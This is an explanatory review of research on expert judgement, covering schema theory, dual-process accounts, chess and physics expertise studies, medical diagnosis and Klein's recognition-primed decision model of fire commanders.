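# Schema-based recognition and analytic deliberation in expert judgement: speed, accuracy and error

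## What schemas, recognition and analysis are

Expert judgement is how physicians, chess players, fire officers and other practised people interpret a case and decide how to act on it. Psychologists have studied it since the mid-twentieth century, and much of their research contrasts two ways of reaching a decision. An expert often interprets a new case using a pattern she already knows and acts within seconds, while a beginner works the case out in steps. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the quick answer, whether more time would improve it, and what causes its errors.

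An invented case shows how recognition differs from analysis. A woman of thirty-five tells a doctor that she sleeps badly. The doctor sees that she is thin, sweating and trembling slightly, with bulging eyes and a swollen neck, and thinks of hyperthyroidism (an overactive thyroid gland) before she has finished speaking. A medical student seeing the same patient starts from her complaint. He writes down the causes of poor sleep he can remember, including anxiety, pain, stimulant drugs and thyroid disease. He asks about each, crosses most of them off, and reaches the same diagnosis after a quarter of an hour. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues, 2023) uses the same physical signs to illustrate a diagnosis at a glance.

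The doctor relied on recognition. She matched the patient to a stored pattern, and the diagnosis came to mind without step-by-step reasoning. Such a pattern may be one remembered patient or a composite of many. The student relied on analytic deliberation, which is conscious, step-by-step reasoning that generates, compares or tests possibilities. He knew most of the same facts about the thyroid but lacked a schema that connected them.

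### Schemas

A schema is a stored structure of knowledge about a kind of situation. It has a place for each feature that such a situation normally has, and an expected value in each place that stands until observation replaces it. The doctor's schema for hyperthyroidism has a place for the pulse, and the expected value there is "fast", so she supposes that the pulse is fast before she has taken it. (Medical researchers call a schema for a disease an illness script.)

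The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett brought the idea of the schema into the study of memory in his book *Remembering* (1932). He defined a schema as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* (Brewer and Nakamura, 1984) starts from this definition. Bartlett had asked English students to read Native American stories and retell them. Their errors consistently moved the stories towards what was familiar in England. One student, for example, changed "paddling a canoe" to "rowing a boat". Bartlett concluded that people fit new material to what they already know, mostly without being aware of it. He also saw that a schema has to cope with novelty. A skilled tennis player can return a ball that arrives where no ball has arrived before, so she cannot be replaying a fixed movement. Likewise, a doctor cannot rely on a fixed response,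 because no two patients are exactly alike.

American psychologists of Bartlett's time studied links between stimulus and response and saw little value in the idea of unconscious mental structures. By the time Bartlett died, his leading students thought his schema theory a failure. It came back in the mid-1970s, largely through the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wanted one account to cover both human thought and machine vision. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) called his version of the schema a frame. The upper part of a frame is fixed and holds whatever is always true of the situation. Below it are slots, which have conditions on what may fill them and start with default values that an observation can easily displace. A frame also includes information about what to expect next and what to do if the expectation fails. Minsky thought that well-chosen defaults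 were a store of useful shortcuts and that badly chosen ones could become "paralyzing collections of irrational biases". He suggested in passing that an expert might use a thousand frames for a job where a layman uses ten, so that she would seem to be a different kind of thinker when she only has more frames.

The psychologist David Rumelhart made the defaults more flexible. In 1977, he and Andrew Ortony proposed that each slot holds a range of possible values, some more typical than others, and that filling one slot changes what a person expects in the rest. A doctor who has noticed bulging eyes should expect Graves' disease, an autoimmune condition, more strongly than other causes of an overactive thyroid. By 1986, Rumelhart had given up the idea that schemas are stored objects. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues used people's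 descriptions of kitchens, offices and other rooms to build a network in which each connection reflected how often two features occur together. Given some features, such a network settles into a combination that fits them well. A "kitchen schema" appears when the input features are typical of a kitchen, although nobody built one into the network. On this account, slots and defaults are a good approximation when a group of features is strongly linked.

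In *A critique of schemata as a theory of human story memory*, Thorndyke and Yekovich (1979) made the more damaging objection that schema theory is so loosely constrained that its supporters can fit it to many results after the fact. The objection still applies. Saying that a doctor was right because she had a good schema, or wrong because she had a bad one, explains neither outcome. The theory becomes useful when it lets someone predict which cases an expert will read quickly and which she will misread. Whether schemas are stored whole or assembled on the spot matters much less here, since the doctor fills in the missing pulse either way.

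### What a schema supplies

Schemas help direct attention, though the evidence on this is mixed. In a 1979 eye-movement study that Brewer and Nakamura describe, people viewing pictures looked longest at objects that clashed with the scene. They looked only slightly longer at objects that were merely irrelevant than at objects that belonged. Some studies of reading find that readers spend more time on material that fits the schema, while others find that they spend less. Even a person with a good schema may therefore miss something that doesn't fit, especially if the clash is subtle.

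There is strong evidence that a schema also fills gaps. Brewer and James Treyens asked people to wait briefly in an office, on the pretext that the apparatus was not ready, then took them elsewhere and asked what had been in the room. People recalled things that had not been there, such as books, all of which one would expect in an office. When asked about absent objects by name, people were more inclined to say they had seen those that a separate group had rated as more typical of an office. In other experiments, such errors increased as the memory aged. Similarly, a doctor who writes up her notes in the evening could record a fast pulse that she never measured.

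Finally, a schema can bring an action to mind. Bower (1979) described how people use scripts, which are schemas for familiar sequences of events such as a meal in a restaurant. A hungry person picks a script that normally ends in being fed, then tries to meet the conditions for starting it. Likewise, when the doctor thinks of hyperthyroidism, a thyroid blood test comes to mind with it.

### Reading the data and testing the schema

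A person can take a schema as given and use it to interpret a piece of evidence, or she can ask whether the evidence supports that schema over an alternative.

Minsky's theory allows for both recognition and analysis. Partial evidence calls up a frame, and a matching process first checks whether the frame is appropriate, then looks for the information needed to fill the slots that cannot keep their defaults. If the match fails, how it failed helps to select a replacement frame.

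People can easily skip the check. A doctor who looks at her patient's trembling hands and sees a thyroid tremor is interpreting the finding. She starts testing the diagnosis when she asks how often she would see such a tremor in someone who takes amphetamines. She will then find that the tremor, the sweating and the thinness hardly help her distinguish thyroid disease from amphetamine use, while the swollen neck does. If she read the tremor as a thyroid tremor because she had already accepted the diagnosis, she cannot fairly count it as a further reason for accepting it. Nobody could make sense of a patient without interpretation, but if she can interpret every finding to fit her schema, she will never discover that she chose the wrong one.

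### The two systems

Many writers describe recognition and deliberation as the work of System 1 and System 2. The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced the labels in 1999, and Daniel Kahneman made them famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In Kahneman's usage, System 1 works automatically, quickly and with little effort, while System 2 directs attention to mental work that needs it, such as a complicated calculation. Güss and Powell (2026), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, compared many rival pairs of terms, partly with software that scores how similar two definitions are, and concluded that the pairs describe much the same thing.

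The merger hides a difference between the steps of one entry in their list, the recognition-primed decision, which they place on the fast side. In this model, developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, an expert recognises a situation, thinks of one action, checks it by imagining it and acts. The recognition is automatic but the imagining is not, at least by the definition that Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. They separate the two types of process by whether they need working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. Type 1 processes run automatically without it, while Type 2 processes depend on it because they involve reasoning about possibilities detached from the immediate situation. Mental simulation is their standard example of Type 2, so Klein's expert uses both types.

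Evans and Stanovich say that Type 1 processing is usually fast, but they do not define it by speed, and they call it a fallacy to assume that a fast process must be Type 1. They also reject the belief that Type 1 processing produces all the biases and Type 2 all the correct answers. Both have stopped using the word "system", which Stanovich coined, because it suggests two places in the brain, whereas Type 1 covers many separate processes.

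Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all assume that an automatic answer comes first and that reflection may then change it. Other theorists think the two processes run side by side and compete. In two-response experiments, as Dewey explains, people must answer a problem very quickly and then have plenty of time to reconsider and answer again. If analytic answers needed deliberation, they should appear mainly at the second attempt. However, *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, a 2023 paper, summarises earlier experiments as showing that most people who end with the analytic answer gave it the first time, and that a tight deadline makes such answers only slightly less common. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) reviewed work on logical, moral and social decisions and found no solid grounds for thinking that any kind of answer can be reached only by deliberation. This research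 mostly uses laboratory problems that involve no professional skill, so it does not settle how surgeons decide, but it does make it unsafe to infer from an answer whether someone reached it by intuition or deliberation.

Response time doesn't reliably show whether someone used recognition or analysis. A practised doctor may complete a two-step check in a second, and someone may answer slowly because they are trying to remember a name. Caddick and colleagues concede that in ordinary practice nobody can know whether a physician is thinking "fast" or "slow" at a given moment, or whether only one process took place.

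### Time limits and time taken

The speed-accuracy trade-off is the loss of accuracy when the same person must decide the same problem in less time. Both the person and the problem must stay the same, and much of the argument about experts comes from comparing different problems.

Imposed time pressure is a limit set from outside, such as a chess clock or an experimenter's deadline. Chosen decision time is how long a person chooses to spend, which depends partly on how hard the case seems. In a study that Caddick and colleagues cite, dermatologists reading slides were significantly faster on the slides they got right. This finding concerns chosen time, so although it shows that diagnosis can be both quick and accurate, it doesn't show that dermatologists could be hurried without making more errors.

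Suppose a dermatologist reads 100 slides at her own pace. She takes five seconds on each of the 80 easy slides and gets 95 per cent of them right. She takes thirty seconds on each of the 20 hard ones and gets 60 per cent right. If she is then limited to five seconds per slide, her results on the easy slides stay the same, but her accuracy on the hard ones falls to 45 per cent, and her total drops from 88 correct to 85. The time limit makes her less accurate, even though her quick answers were far more accurate than her slow ones when she set her own pace.

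The example also shows how an average can make a loss look small. The whole loss fell on a fifth of the slides, and those slides may come from the patients who most needed an expert. A different mix of easy and hard cases would change the total even if the doctor's skill stayed the same.

### Who counts as an expert

Researchers identify experts by measured performance, by the judgement of peers or by years of experience, and the choice of criterion can determine a study's result. Measured performance is the best criterion where it exists. A chess rating is calculated from a player's results, and a researcher can compare a pathologist's readings with what later happened to the patients. Peers know who gets the difficult cases, but they also respond to confidence and fluency, and they may seldom learn how a colleague's decisions turned out.

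Years of experience are the weakest guide to expertise, though the easiest to count. Caddick and colleagues review converging evidence that physicians further from their training tend to do worse on tests of medical knowledge and to give poorer care. Some of this may reflect specialisation, since a doctor who has treated one organ for twenty years has had little reason to remember what they learned about the others. Total hours of deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to improve a particular aspect of performance, do not adequately explain expert performance either. The quality of the practice and accurate feedback also matter.

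A study that selects experts by seniority and finds their quick judgements poor may have shown only that seniority does not guarantee skill. People who favour intuition can misuse this point by refusing to count anyone who makes a mistake as an expert. Researchers can prevent this by setting the criterion for expertise before they look at the decisions.

### Four views of expertise

Herbert Simon, who studied chess players, and Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders, hold that expertise is largely recognition based on many stored patterns. The psychologists Paul Meehl and Daniel Kahneman and the emergency physician Pat Croskerry argue that expert impressions go wrong in predictable ways and need formal rules or deliberate checks. The psychologist Jerad Moxley, and Michael Vidulich and Pamela Tsang, who work on human performance in aviation, hold that skilled deliberation is also part of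 expertise, so the best performers deliberate better too. Geoffrey Norman, a researcher in medical education, attributes errors to missing knowledge rather than speed, and thinks that telling doctors to slow down does little good if they never learned about the disease.

These positions overlap more than they seem to. In Klein's account, experts check their plans, and Kahneman accepts that some intuitions are skilled. The positions differ on whether a given field offers cues regular enough to learn from, and on when reading evidence through a schema is sound and when it is circular. They also differ on how much accuracy experts lose under time pressure, how much doctors gain by taking longer, and whether someone who has settled on the wrong schema is likely to notice.

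## How experts and novices see the same problem

Whether to trust an expert's quick judgement depends partly on what the expert has stored in memory over years of practice. Researchers have studied this mainly in chess, physics and medicine, usually by giving experts and beginners the same material and comparing what they do with it.

### Choosing a move

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players of different strengths an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. He found no large difference in how far ahead grandmasters and amateurs looked. The strongest players considered about as many moves as the weaker ones, but they thought mainly about good moves. Weaker players spent considerable time working out the consequences of bad moves, according to the summary of his results in *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973). De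 Groot remarked that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that de Groot's experiment may have been too weak to detect a real difference in depth. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players’ Thinking Revisited*, gave one of de Groot's positions to 48 Swiss players, in four groups of twelve. He classed them by Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, on which 200 points is one standard deviation. (In chess, "Expert" is the name of the class just below master.)

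| | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo range | 2200–2450 | 2000–2200 | 1800–2000 | 1600–1800 |
| Positions examined | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Average depth, in single moves by either side | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Minutes of orientation before calculating | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

The masters chose better moves than the Class A and Class B players. The groups did not differ reliably in how many positions they examined, but they did in the other three measures. Holding was therefore right that stronger players look deeper, though only by about 0.6 of a move for every 200 Elo points. Depth accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in the quality of the chosen move. Calculation alone less easily explains why the masters chose better moves than the Class A players after considering half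 as many first moves.

Search depth may even fall again among the strongest players. In an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma that Gobet describes, players of about 2200 Elo examined 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster examined 23 and looked less far ahead. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) revisited the question seventy years after de Groot and also supports his overall conclusions. Something narrows a master's choice of moves before he starts to calculate, and Klein made the same claim about fire commanders in his recognition-primed model.

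### Chunks

De Groot had also noticed that masters could look at a position for five seconds and then put nearly every piece back in its place. Chase and Simon repeated this test with a master, a Class A player and a beginner. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one look at a middle-game position with 24 to 26 pieces, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon put the same pieces on random squares, all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions, and playing strength made no difference.

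The random boards are evidence against the idea that masters simply have better memories. Chase and Simon proposed that a master sees chunks, which are familiar groups of elements, in this case chess pieces, that a person stores and retrieves as one unit. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, but one item can be a label for a whole group, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it. Similarly, anyone who knows English can glance at the word "chessboard" and write down its ten letters, while someone who has never seen the Latin alphabet has to remember ten shapes.

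To find where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon timed the gaps between piece placements. They had the players copy a position that stayed in view, and assumed that each glance picked up one chunk. Pieces placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds, so Chase and Simon treated any longer gap in the memory test as a boundary between chunks. Pieces within the same chunk stood next to each other, defended each other or matched in colour and type far more often than they would by chance. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three very common kinds: pawn chains, castled-king positions and clusters of pieces of one colour.

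If everyone's short-term memory holds the same number of chunks, a master's chunks should be larger than a beginner's but no more numerous. In middle games the master's first chunk was larger, at 3.8 pieces against 2.4, but the prediction failed because he also recalled more chunks, 7.7 against 5.3. The experiment also tested only one master, so his peculiarities could be mistaken for traits of masters in general. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later repetition of the experiment, confirms the two-second boundary but reports that its masters used substantially larger chunks than he did.

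Researchers have only estimated how many chunks a chess master knows. The usual figure comes from a 1973 computer simulation, in which Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a program would need 10,000 to 100,000 patterns to recall positions as well as a master. Writers often shorten this range to 50,000, or quote only its upper part, 50,000 to 100,000. Holding thought 50,000 was too high, while later simulations have used 300,000. The number depends on how large a chunk the model allows and how exactly a pattern must match, so it is safer to conclude only that a master knows a great many patterns and needs years to learn them.

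### Templates and random boards

The original theory also had trouble explaining how masters remember positions. Masters can do another task between seeing a board and reconstructing it with little loss of recall, and they can recall several boards shown one after another. If they were only holding a few labels in short-term memory, the other task or the next board should have pushed those labels out. They also couldn't have learned each position as a new chunk, because that takes about eight seconds.

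In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon explain chess masters' memory for positions with templates. A template is a large chunk, built much like Minsky's frame, with a fixed core and slots that often have default values. In one template their program learned, the core contains thirteen pieces, including white pawns on c4 and e4 and a black bishop on g7. The slots hold the white king on g1, a white rook on e1 and a black knight on d7. A player can fill a slot in about a quarter of a second, so a master who recognises the opening knows half the board at once and can add several more pieces in a five-second look. Unlike Minsky, Gobet and Simon gave a time for each step and could check it.

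Twenty chess players saw positions for between one and sixty seconds. After one second, masters recalled real positions about as well as Experts did after ten, and only slightly worse than Class A players did after thirty. Masters came close to their best recall after about three seconds. A computer program matched the human results well for both real and random positions.

Stronger chess players recall even random positions slightly better than weaker ones, although Chase and Simon's experiment had not shown this. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected thirteen experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group beat the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's experiment, which had three players. Most of the others had also been too small for the difference to reach statistical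 significance, so researchers had reported no effect. Players recalled about one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five in real positions. Stronger players did not seem to be guessing more often, since they put no more pieces on wrong squares. They probably did better because a random board contains a few familiar pairs and trios by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will spot more of them. If so, the advantage supports the theory of chunks. It is harder to explain with theories that credit masters with a deeper understanding of the position, because a random position has nothing deeper to understand.

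The recall experiments test memory for positions, so they cannot show on their own that patterns bring good moves to mind. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) provide better evidence. They asked chess players who specialised in particular openings to recall positions and solve problems, both inside and outside their specialism. Within it, the players did about as well as players a full standard deviation stronger. Each player had the same general chess skill, including the ability to calculate, in both cases, so the gain must come from knowing that kind of position.

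### Sorting physics problems

Experts and beginners in physics can disagree about what a problem is about. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a term of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems, each on a card, by how they would solve them. The students did this without pencil or paper.

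The two groups made almost the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, and participants nearly reproduced their own piles when they sorted the cards again. But the groups put different problems together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight doctoral students paired problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved with the same law, such as the conservation of energy. Chi and colleagues used "surface structure" for the objects and terms in a problem, and "deep structure" for the law that solves it.

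The researchers then wrote twenty new problems in which similar surface features did not mean that the same physical law applied. One undergraduate sorted entirely by surface features. He labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, although both required the conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted all but one of the problems by the laws the researchers had in mind. A fourth-year student's sorting fell in between. He recognised that several problems were about forces but put those with springs in a separate group. This second study illustrates the contrast but is weak evidence for it, because it describes only one person at each level and the professor had already spent a long time thinking about the problems for another task.

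Not all beginners sort problems as the eight undergraduates in Chi and colleagues' study did. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh ran a similar test with three entire classes, using some of the original problems, and their findings differed. The contrast between sorting by surface features and sorting by principle is therefore one of degree, and some first-year students may already sort largely by principle.

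On the first sort, the undergraduates were faster, taking 30 seconds per problem while the doctoral students took 45. Readers can see immediately that a problem contains a ramp, but they have to work out for themselves which law solves it, because the card doesn't state it. When both groups repeated the sort, having already done that work, they needed only about 12 seconds per problem.

### Working forward and working backward

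A block starts from rest at the top of a frictionless ramp that is 5 metres long and slopes at 30 degrees. How fast is it moving at the bottom?

A beginner typically starts from the goal, the speed *v*, and looks for an equation that contains it. For an object that starts from rest and accelerates steadily, *v*² = 2*ax*, where *x* is the distance and *a* the acceleration. The distance is 5 metres, but the acceleration is unknown, so finding it becomes the new goal. Newton's second law gives *a* = *F*/*m*, so the beginner next needs the force, which is the part of gravity that acts along the ramp, *F* = *mg* sin 30°. The mass cancels, leaving *a* = 9.8 × 0.5 = 4.9 metres per second squared. The beginner can then return to the first equation and get *v*² = 2 × 4.9 × 5 = 49, so the speed is 7 metres per second.

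A practised solver starts from the givens. For a block on a smooth slope, she writes down the force, uses it to find the acceleration, and uses the acceleration to find the speed. These are the same three equations in the opposite order, and she never has to keep an unfinished goal in mind. She may also see that the block drops 2.5 metres without friction and go straight to the conservation of energy: *mgh* = ½*mv*², where *h* is the drop, so *v* = √(2 × 9.8 × 2.5) = 7 m/s. The ramp no longer matters, so a pendulum that swings down through 2.5 metres is the same problem. If the question asked how long the slide takes, she would need the acceleration, 4.9 m/s², which gives a time of 7/4.9, or about 1.4 seconds. Chi and colleagues used a pair of problems like this, identical except for the question.

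*Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) presents two computer models, a less competent one that worked backward and a more competent one that worked forward. The models also differed in how automatically they applied a chosen principle. Together they accounted well for the order in which people apply principles. Larkin and her co-authors wanted to do more than rename the skill. In another article that year, quoted by Hambrick (1998), they compared words such as "talent" and "intuition" to the claim of Molière's physician that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive property".

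However, the direction in which someone works is a poor test of expertise by itself. Trafton and Reiser report that beginners learning the programming language LISP tend to reason forward, from the input data towards the goal. Anyone can start from the information given, but working forward succeeds in the ramp problem because the solver already knows which of the many quantities she could calculate will be needed. *Expertise in Problem Solving*, a review of the physics research, reports that some weaker students lack the necessary facts and many do not know when a fact applies. Without either kind of knowledge, they miss the inference on which the solution depends.

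### From causal chains to illness scripts

Medical students learn how diseases work before they have seen many patients. Henny Boshuizen and Henk Schmidt proposed that the students' knowledge then changes in three stages. Jaarsma, Jarodzka and colleagues described and tested these stages in *Expertise in clinical pathology* (2015).

In the first stage, for example, a student explains the thyroid patient's sweating through a network of causes. The gland releases too much hormone, the hormone makes cells use energy faster, this produces heat, and the patient sweats to lose it. After reasoning this way many times on the wards, the student starts to skip the intermediate steps. "Too much thyroid hormone" now stands for the whole chain, and he goes from it directly to sweating and weight loss. Boshuizen and Schmidt call this encapsulation. In the last stage, he has an illness script, which includes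 the kind of person who gets the disease, what goes wrong in the body and how the disease presents. As long as each new finding fits the script, he doesn't need to reason actively.

Jaarsma and colleagues asked 13 pathologists, 12 trainees and 13 second-year medical students to diagnose seven slides of colon tissue, using a digital microscope that recorded every movement. The pathologists worked at lower magnification, moved the slide less and tended to describe what they saw as a diagnosis. The students searched in detail, described features such as colour and shape, and gave long chains of reasons. Both patterns fit the theory's predictions. The trainees took longest to decide and checked the most relevant areas, so they were not simply halfway between the other two groups. The researchers had expected the pathologists to reach the informative parts of the slide first, but they reached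 them later, perhaps because they surveyed the whole slide before zooming in. The participants gave their reasons only after choosing a diagnosis, so the pathologists' short explanations may partly reflect how pathologists talk to each other.

Doctors, like physicists, look for the deep structure of a problem. When a patient says that her knee blew up last night, the physician thinks "acute swelling of a single large joint", a description that already excludes many diseases. *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History* (Nierenberg, Jennings and Nair, 2020) reviews research on such descriptions. Experienced clinicians remember no more about a case than beginners do, but more of what they remember is relevant. Mathieu Nendaz and Georges Bordage taught students to describe cases in these abstract terms, but the training alone did not make their diagnoses more accurate. The terms are useful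 to someone who knows which diseases each one distinguishes.

A script summarises many patients, but doctors also use individual cases. Lee Brooks, Geoffrey Norman and Scott Allen showed in 1991 that the diagnosis of a skin condition depends partly on how closely the new case resembles a particular earlier one. Such a resemblance can mislead. In an experiment by Rose Hatala and colleagues, described by Caddick and colleagues, trainees in family medicine practised reading electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Each practice electrocardiogram came with a few lines about the patient and the correct diagnosis. When an irrelevant detail in a later test case, such as the patient's job, matched a practice case, the trainees were more likely to repeat the earlier diagnosis, which was now wrong.

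Practising doctors can be swayed in a similar way. After one of their patients on the anticoagulant warfarin had a severe bleed, physicians were about 20 per cent less likely to prescribe it to others with the same heart condition, and the effect lasted at least a year. Warfarin is a standard treatment for such patients, and one patient's bleed is very weak evidence about the next patient's risk.

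### Faster and more accurate

Experienced doctors can diagnose faster and more accurately than students. *Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns* (Cortese, Hruska and colleagues, 2026) compared ten practising gastroenterologists with ten second-year medical students on sixteen written cases, half of them easy and half hard. The gastroenterologists chose the correct diagnosis in 77 per cent of cases and the students in 62 per cent. On average, the gastroenterologists answered in 5.5 seconds and the students in 8.2.

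Those seconds measure how long participants took to choose from four possible answers, not how long they took to reach a diagnosis. Everyone had 80 seconds to read the case before the answers appeared and timing began, so a gastroenterologist might well have already made up her mind and needed only to find her answer on the list. The abstract adds that the experts' advantage was greatest on easy cases, but the analysis found no significant interaction between expertise and difficulty, and with ten people in each group it could easily have missed one.

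Even with a better clock, the comparison would not show whether answering faster reduces accuracy. An adult reads a page faster than a seven-year-old and makes fewer mistakes because the adult knows more words. Likewise, the gastroenterologists had years more knowledge than the students, which can make answers both faster and more accurate. Measuring a speed-accuracy trade-off would have required giving the same gastroenterologists comparable cases under different time limits. Experts made to answer after two seconds might fall to 65 per cent accuracy and still beat unhurried students, or they might lose no accuracy at all. The published figures are compatible with either result.

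### Where the contrast breaks down

Novices use recognition too. The undergraduates in Chi's experiment matched patterns readily, and faster than the doctoral students, but the patterns were "ramp" or "spinning disc". A beginner who treats every problem with a ramp as the same problem goes wrong because the ramp does not determine the solution. The trainees misled by a patient's job made the same kind of mistake, despite having much more training than the undergraduates.

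Experts also deliberate. Chess masters choose among fewer moves than weaker players, but they still examine dozens of positions before they move. Jaarsma and colleagues note that medical experts diagnose familiar cases at once, but form and test hypotheses when a case is unfamiliar. They also test hypotheses better than trainees do, because they start from better ones. In Boshuizen and Schmidt's account, doctors' later concepts incorporate their causal knowledge of the body, so a doctor who has no script that fits a case can in principle still reason about what in the body could produce the findings.

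Recognition also requires enough information to form a pattern. Nierenberg and colleagues report the objection that a clinician has little of this information when an interview begins and must decide what to ask to get it. A sixty-year-old smoker with high blood pressure, crushing chest pain and shortness of breath gives most of it in a sentence, and a physician sees the likely diagnosis almost immediately. The same physician works through a complex disturbance of the blood's acidity step by step.

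## The case for recognition: decisions without comparing options

Herbert Simon thought that stored patterns explain expert intuition as well as memory for chess positions. A cue in the situation lets the expert retrieve information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. Simon (1992) wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Most people can recognise a friend across a street without being able to explain how, and on Simon's account a grandmaster who sees a strong move at once is recognising the chess position in the same way.

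In a passage reproduced on the website Farnam Street, Simon extends this idea beyond chess, crediting the same skill to experienced managers and to people who have learned to get by in a slum. He also points to fast chess, where a grandmaster who has to move almost at once has time for little more than reacting to the first cues he notices. He may fall below grandmaster standard but will nearly always still play like a master.

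Intuition in this sense isn't necessarily reliable, since novices also recognise patterns and can be misled by them. To show that experts decide well by recognition, researchers have to find out how experts decide and measure how good the results are. Gary Klein has worked on both, but his evidence on how experts decide is much fuller.

### One option at a time

In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, an experienced person first recognises a situation as a familiar kind. She then knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what to expect next and what people typically do (Klein, 1993, *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*).

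One of his examples is a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander found flames rising inside a laundry chute and took it for a vertical shaft fire. He had seen no smoke from outside, so he thought it had only just started. His goal was to put it out before it spread. The cue he needed was how far up the chute the fire had climbed, and he expected his crews to get above it in time. The action was obvious to him because firefighters attack a shaft fire from above, so he sent the crews upstairs with hoses.

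The expectation also let him discover that he was wrong, when the crews reported that the fire had already got past them. The commander walked back to the front of the building, saw smoke coming from under the eaves, and pictured the fire reaching the top floor and pushing smoke along the hall. He now thought the whole building was in danger. Without comparing options, he replaced his plan, called for more crews and began a search for the residents, using a front stairway that had not mattered to him a few minutes earlier.

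If there is time, the expert checks the typical action by imagining how it would go in this case. If it works in her imagination, she does it. If she sees a flaw, she tries to repair the plan, and if she can't, she considers the next most typical action. If there is no time, she takes the most typical action without checking it. In another incident, a driver lay unconscious in a car that had rolled over, and firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutter they normally used. Their commander noticed that the roof supports had snapped. He imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, including the angle of the lift and how to support the driver's back. He went through it again and still saw no problem, so he gave the order, and the rescue succeeded.

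### The first option that works

Simon used the term satisficing for taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) pointed out in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* that he did not explain how people can count on finding an acceptable option without listing them all. They answered that, with experience, good options are among the first that people think of.

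The order in which options come to mind matters because a person who stops at the first acceptable one never considers the rest. Suppose that ten actions are possible, two of them would work, and imagining each one takes 15 seconds. Someone who thinks of them in random order will imagine 3.7 on average to find one that works, which takes 55 seconds. An expert who thinks of a workable action first takes 15 seconds.

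Klein and colleagues describe a rescue in which the first option the commander thought of would not work. A semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down across the supports of a road sign, with two firefighters holding her. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens at the front. Turning her over to fasten it would have endangered all three of them, and fastening it from behind would have strained her back. He then thought of a rescue strap, which had the same drawback, and of other ways to use the strap, but none was simple enough. Finally he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder and which can be buckled from behind. He considered the four options one after another, in less than a minute.

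The belt was made to go over a firefighter's heavy coat, so it was too big for the woman, and she slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Firefighters no longer used ropes much for rescues, so he had not thought of it. He had missed the flaw in the belt when he mentally simulated the rescue, but formally comparing his four options would not have led him to think of the rope either.

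Klein gives several arguments for satisficing. Fires grow exponentially, so a workable order now is often worth more than a better one in five minutes. A commander who considers one option at a time always has one ready to carry out, while a commander halfway through a formal comparison does not yet know which to choose. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, adds that imagining a plan can improve it, while comparing plans only ranks them. He also argues that the hardest choices often matter least, since options that are hard to tell apart should lead to similar results. That doesn't follow when a choice is hard because the commander lacks information, as when two routes into a burning building look equally safe but one is about to collapse.

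### The fireground study

Klein and colleagues built the model from interviews with 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience and all had at least twelve. The researchers had expected the officers to compare two options at a time, and had considered even that a radical idea. Each officer described a difficult incident from start to finish. The interviewer then drew up a timeline and asked, at each decision point, what else the officer could have done and how he had chosen. Interviewers looked first for calculation and comparison, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found neither.

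The interviews covered 32 incidents and 156 decision points. The researchers counted three stages of one enormous fire at an oil pumping station as separate incidents.

| | All incidents | Without the pumping station | Pumping station only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision points | 156 | 134 | 22 |
| Matched the situation to experience | 127 (81%) | 117 (87%) | 10 (45%) |
| Deliberated between options | 18 (12%) | 10 (7%) | 8 (36%) |
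| Constructed a new option | 11 (7%) | 7 (5%) | 4 (18%) |
| Decided in under a minute | 122 (78%) | 116 (87%) | 6 (27%) |

Only three of the 127 matches were to a specific earlier event. In one, a billboard above a burning building reminded the commander of another billboard that had fallen off a roof, so he moved the crowd back. Otherwise the officers recognised a general type of situation, probably because hundreds of similar fires had merged in their memories. The 127 also include three decisions in which a commander acted because the pattern did not fit, as when one ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed. When officers did deliberate, they usually compared two options on one criterion. For example, one officer had to get a firefighter into an attic, either up the remains of a burnt staircase or by a hand ladder, and chose the ladder because it seemed safer.

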